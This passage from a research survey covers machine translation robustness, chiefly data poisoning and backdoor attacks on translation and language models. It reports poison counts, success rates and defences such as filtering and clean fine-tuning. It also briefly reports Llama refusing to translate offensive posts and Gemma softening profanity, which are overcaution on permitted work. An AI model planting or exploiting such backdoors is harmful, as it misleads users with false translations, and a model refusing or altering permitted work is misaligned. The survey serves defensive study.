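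Other failures were more serious. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, refused to translate 3% of the posts in PFSMB, often because they contained offensive language, and up to 8% when instructed to preserve profanity. Gemma tended to soften swear words. It also misread *stoplé*, a phonetic spelling of the French for "please", as "stopped", with or without instructions. Random swaps and deletions hardly ever produce spellings like that, so a model with a good COMET-slope may still misread them.

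Language models can also misinterpret the whole task, because they work from an instruction, which older translation systems did not have. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) puts errors into the instruction instead of the text. In one reply, the model treated the text as a Caesar cipher, in which each letter stands for another.

Recent competitions and benchmarks put more emphasis on this kind of writing. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) lists social media posts, collected with screenshots, as one of the four kinds of text in that year's test. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) describes a collection of texts with slang and newly coined words. It also measures whether a translation keeps the writer's tone, so a system can correct every typo and still fail.

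### Accidental errors and chosen ones

All the typo experiments in these studies insert errors without using the model to choose them, so COMET-slope measures only robustness to accidental errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found that a model can handle random edits well and still fail on edits chosen using its gradients.

In the French experiments, Yu and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly by the margin between its best and second-best answers. Typos and missing accents made answers wrong mostly in the quarter with the smallest margins, and rarely in the others. Random errors affect all questions alike, so the average drop in accuracy is small. An attacker who can try many inputs would probably target the close cases, which arise in translation almost wherever two words fit about equally well.

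Pretraining alone did not protect Zephyr from jailbreaks, and these experiments did not measure how much the single worst typo in a sentence could damage a translation by NLLB, Tower or GPT-3.5.

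## Deliberately planted training text

An attacker who gets text into the training data can make the system return a translation the attacker wants when a user types an ordinary, correctly spelled sentence. Researchers call this data poisoning, and they call the hidden response to a chosen phrase a backdoor. Unlike exploiting a damaging typo, data poisoning doesn't require control over the sentence that the system translates.

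Robustness to noisy input does not protect a model against planted text, because the input contains no noise. The model has learned a false translation from repeated examples, just as it learns correct ones. Planted pairs all contain the same error, like the repeated wrong pairs that a model reproduced exactly in experiments by Raunak and colleagues.

Outsiders can plant text in training data because developers collect it from far more websites than anyone could read. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text left in the comment section of a web page would end up in the training data of an English language model. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The usual extraction software kept 72% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the quality filters. Multiplying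 these rates gives about 0.13% of all pages, twice Wikipedia's share of a recent training collection. The researchers altered saved copies of pages instead of posting on live sites, so their estimate ignores spam protection that would block some comments.

### Planted sentence pairs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, tried to make German-to-English systems translate the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" and the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". They first checked whether sentence pairs with these mistranslations would get past the software that built ParaCrawl. It extracted 35.2% of the planted pairs from saved copies of bilingual news pages, compared with 42.3% of correct pairs. The software's filter, Bicleaner, was on a strict setting, but one wrong word in an otherwise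 good translation makes little difference to its score.

They then trained transformers on about 197,000 pairs from TED talks. When no other training sentence contained the targeted phrase, 16 planted pairs were enough for the false translation to appear in more than 60% of test sentences containing "help refugees". Correct examples made the attack harder. With 16 correct pairs for "immigrants" in the data, an attacker needed about twice as many planted pairs to reach 80%. The number of pairs mattered as well as their ratio, since the attack worked better with 1,024 correct and 1,024 planted pairs than with 16 of each.

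A much larger test used 29.6 million pairs and the design of the system that won the 2019 WMT competition. The target was again "immigrants".

| Planted pairs | False translations | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The training data also contained 6,356 pairs that translated the word correctly. When 2,048 pairs were planted, the correct ones outnumbered them about three to one, yet the false translation appeared more than half the time. Xu and colleagues don't explain this. The planted sentences may have resembled the test sentences more closely than the correct ones did.

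BLEU scores did not reveal the planted pairs. In the smaller experiments, BLEU on sentences about immigrants even rose as the number of planted pairs grew, because each pair was, apart from one word, a good translation on that subject. A developer who checked quality on that subject would have had a reason to keep the data.

### How back-translation carries planted text

Back-translation relies on the target side being trustworthy. If an attacker wrote some of it, the model learns to produce the attacker's text.

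*Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu et al., 2021) gives the example of someone planting English sentences that call Albert Einstein "dopey". If the back-translator renders "dopey" in German, the resulting pair is a faithful translation of an insult, and the model trained on it mostly learns to translate the insult when a user types it. But translation models sometimes leave words out, and if the German mentions only Einstein, the pair trains the model to add "dopey" where the source has nothing like it. With planted text, the same word goes missing next to the same name each time, while accidental omissions affect different words.

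Wang and colleagues trained German-to-English models on 200,000 real pairs from talks and 200,000 back-translated news sentences, and planted 1,024 English sentences for each target. In one version they inserted the unwanted word, and in the other they kept only sentences where the back-translator had dropped it. The table shows how many translations of sentences about the target contained the unwanted word.

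| Target and planted word | Occurrences of the target in clean data | Word inserted | Word inserted and dropped in back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, "madman" | 14 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Albert Einstein, "dopey" | 21 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| cigarette, "wholesome" | 77 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth, "flat" | 342 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

For rare names, plain insertion worked at least as well as the more careful version, so omission can't be the only mechanism. The decoder also learns from the English side alone that one word tends to accompany the other. For a common word such as "earth", the correct examples outweighed that association, and the attack depended on omissions.

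The same happened with a larger dataset of five million real pairs and five million back-translated sentences. The name Einstein occurred 724 times, and 1,024 plainly altered sentences changed only 0.7% of the translations. The version that used omissions remained effective when the planted sentences made up 0.02% of the monolingual text. That model scored 33.5 BLEU, compared with 33.1 for a clean one, so the planted text again could not be detected from the test score.

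Planted text seems to spread less easily through other synthetic data than through back-translation. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, a 2025 paper on data written by poisoned language models, reports that under 0.1% of such data contained the planted material, because the questions used to generate it were rarely about the attacker's subject. Back-translation doesn't have this limit, because it uses the planted sentence itself as the training target.

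### More languages and larger models

In a multilingual system, text planted in one language pair can affect translation in another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained models on 98.8 million sentence pairs in six languages and planted 1,024 sentence pairs, all in Malay–Javanese. The false word then appeared in 13% to 20% of test sentences translated from Indonesian to English, a direction for which they had planted nothing. BLEU for that direction changed by at most 0.2 points. A native speaker who rated 50 translations from English into Indonesian gave the poisoned model 7.1 out of 10 for quality and the clean model 7.4.

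The error spreads through shared spelling. Malay and Indonesian have many words in common, and the model apparently learned to react to the word in either language. When the researchers planted words in Tamil, which has its own script, the attack affected translation from Tamil but not from English to Indonesian. Small languages are attractive targets because few people can check the data, and Graf and colleagues add that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text in such a language.

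Published work on planted text in translation systems built from large language models is scarce. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) examines backdoors that cross between languages in multilingual language models. The most informative experiments on model size don't involve translation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Every model trained with 250 planted documents produced gibberish after a certain trigger, but none did with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

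They also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, a behaviour closer to a translation error. Success again depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Larger models therefore do not need proportionally more planted text, at least for these simple behaviours.

This seems to conflict with the translation results, where 16 pairs were enough in a small corpus but 512 did almost nothing in a large one. The likely reason is that a larger translation corpus adds correct translations of "immigrants", which counteract the planted ones, whereas ordinary text presumably almost never contains the trigger that Souly and colleagues used, so more clean text adds almost no examples of the correct behaviour. If this is right, a growing corpus protects common words but does little for a rare name.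 Nobody has tested this on a large translation model.

Graf and colleagues' experiments also fit the idea that the absolute amount of planted text matters. They planted claims that one brand was better than another and measured how often models preferred the promoted brand. A 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% planted text and a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% had seen similar amounts of it, roughly 280,000 and 260,000 tokens, and their preferences shifted by 11.1 and 9.5 percentage points. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which tests planted gibberish and language switching, reports that sensitivity also changes as training proceeds, so model size is not the only influence.

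There is little evidence on how a translation model's size affects how easily it can be poisoned. Xu and colleagues compared three architectures and found the transformer the easiest to poison, although it had the fewest parameters (61 million, against 129 and 187 million for the others). It also translated best, and they suggest that a model that learns correct translations better also learns false ones better.

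### Defences

**Adding trusted data.** Correct examples of a phrase make it harder to hijack, but a developer would have to guess which phrases need protection. A more general defense is to repeat the trusted parallel data so that back-translations count for less. In the experiments with planted monolingual text, this gave only partial protection and lowered BLEU by more than two points. Most of that drop occurred because the trusted data consisted of talks and the test set of news, so it might be smaller with better-matched data. In the larger experiment, the attack that used omissions still succeeded 43% of the time when the real pairs counted eight times.

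**Further training on clean data** had the best results. Xu and colleagues poisoned a model's first round of training and then fine-tuned it on clean news commentary. The false translation survived in at most 3% of cases. This is an average over attacks with 2 to 8,192 planted pairs, so the rate may have been higher for the largest attacks. The clean data was also nearly twice the size of the original training set, which is unusually large for fine-tuning.

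Results for language models are similar but less complete. Clean instruction tuning reduced the brand preference from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest model Graf and colleagues trained, but only from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest. In the language-switching experiment, continued clean training weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been spread through training.

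Fine-tuning protects a model against planted text only if the fine-tuning data is clean. The 2019 competition winner was originally trained on clean data, but 32 planted pairs in the fine-tuning data made it produce the false translation almost 80% of the time. A developer with limited time should therefore check the fine-tuning data first, since it is the last and smallest dataset.

Standard filters are designed to remove bad translations, so they miss many planted pairs, which are mostly good translations. In the multilingual study, discarding the 20% of the data with the lowest language identification scores left between 51% and nearly 100% of the planted pairs, depending on the type. A filter based on similarity in meaning left over 90%.

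A filter designed to catch planted text did better. The filter, from *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022), matches words across each sentence pair and uses a language model to find fragments whose removal or replacement makes the English more fluent. The results below are for German to English.

| Planted change | Planted pairs found | False translations, before and after filtering |
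|---|---|---|
| One word added to a parallel pair | 78.1% | 89.1% → 20.0% |
| A longer phrase added | 49.2% | 83.0% → 41.3% |
| One word replaced by another | 11.5% | 57.9% → 40.5% |
| One word added to monolingual text | 69.5% | 34.1% → 5.2% |
| The same, dropped in back-translation | 78.0% | 63.8% → 10.7% |

The filter also removed many harmless sentences, but not enough to affect BLEU. Its results varied by attack and language, which the averages don't show. Among the attacks with longer phrases, it missed those on "vaccine" and "immigrant" but stopped nearly all the others. For Czech, it found only 2% of the sentence pairs with longer phrases. Replacements are hard to detect because "we must stop immigrants" is as fluent as "we must help immigrants". The method also needs a good language model for the target language, and the smallest languages don't have one.

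Searching the training data for a sensitive phrase can miss planted examples. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a model that translated the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" after training on planted examples, some of which did not contain the German word for "iced".

To defend against planted text, Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they did not test either idea. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, check the input when the system is in use, by deleting a word and looking for a drastic change in the output. This suits a nonsense trigger better than a word like "immigrants", since deleting that word changes a correct translation too. Half of their training data was poisoned, far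 more than in a realistic attack.

Tagging back-translations might also help by confining a planted behavior to tagged input, but the studies of planted text did not test this.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training can weaken planted triggers in classifiers. In one experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), it reduced a trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% or less. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues found that for images the benefit depends on whether the changes used in training resemble the trigger.

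*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) notes that ordinary adversarial training had often failed to remove backdoors from language models in earlier work, and reports that latent adversarial training was much more successful on five poisoned models. The researchers needed a rough idea of the harmful output but did not need to know the trigger. Developers can now practise removing backdoors on *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English–French language models whose makers planted harmless triggers that switch the output language.

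None of these experiments tested translation, where there is reason to expect less from adversarial training. A trigger in an image is a small addition that a classifier should ignore, and adversarial training teaches it to do so. In the translation attacks, the trigger is often a meaningful word that the model has to translate, such as "immigrants". Adversarial training would alter the words around it but still treat the planted translation as correct, which could make the model produce the false translation more reliably.
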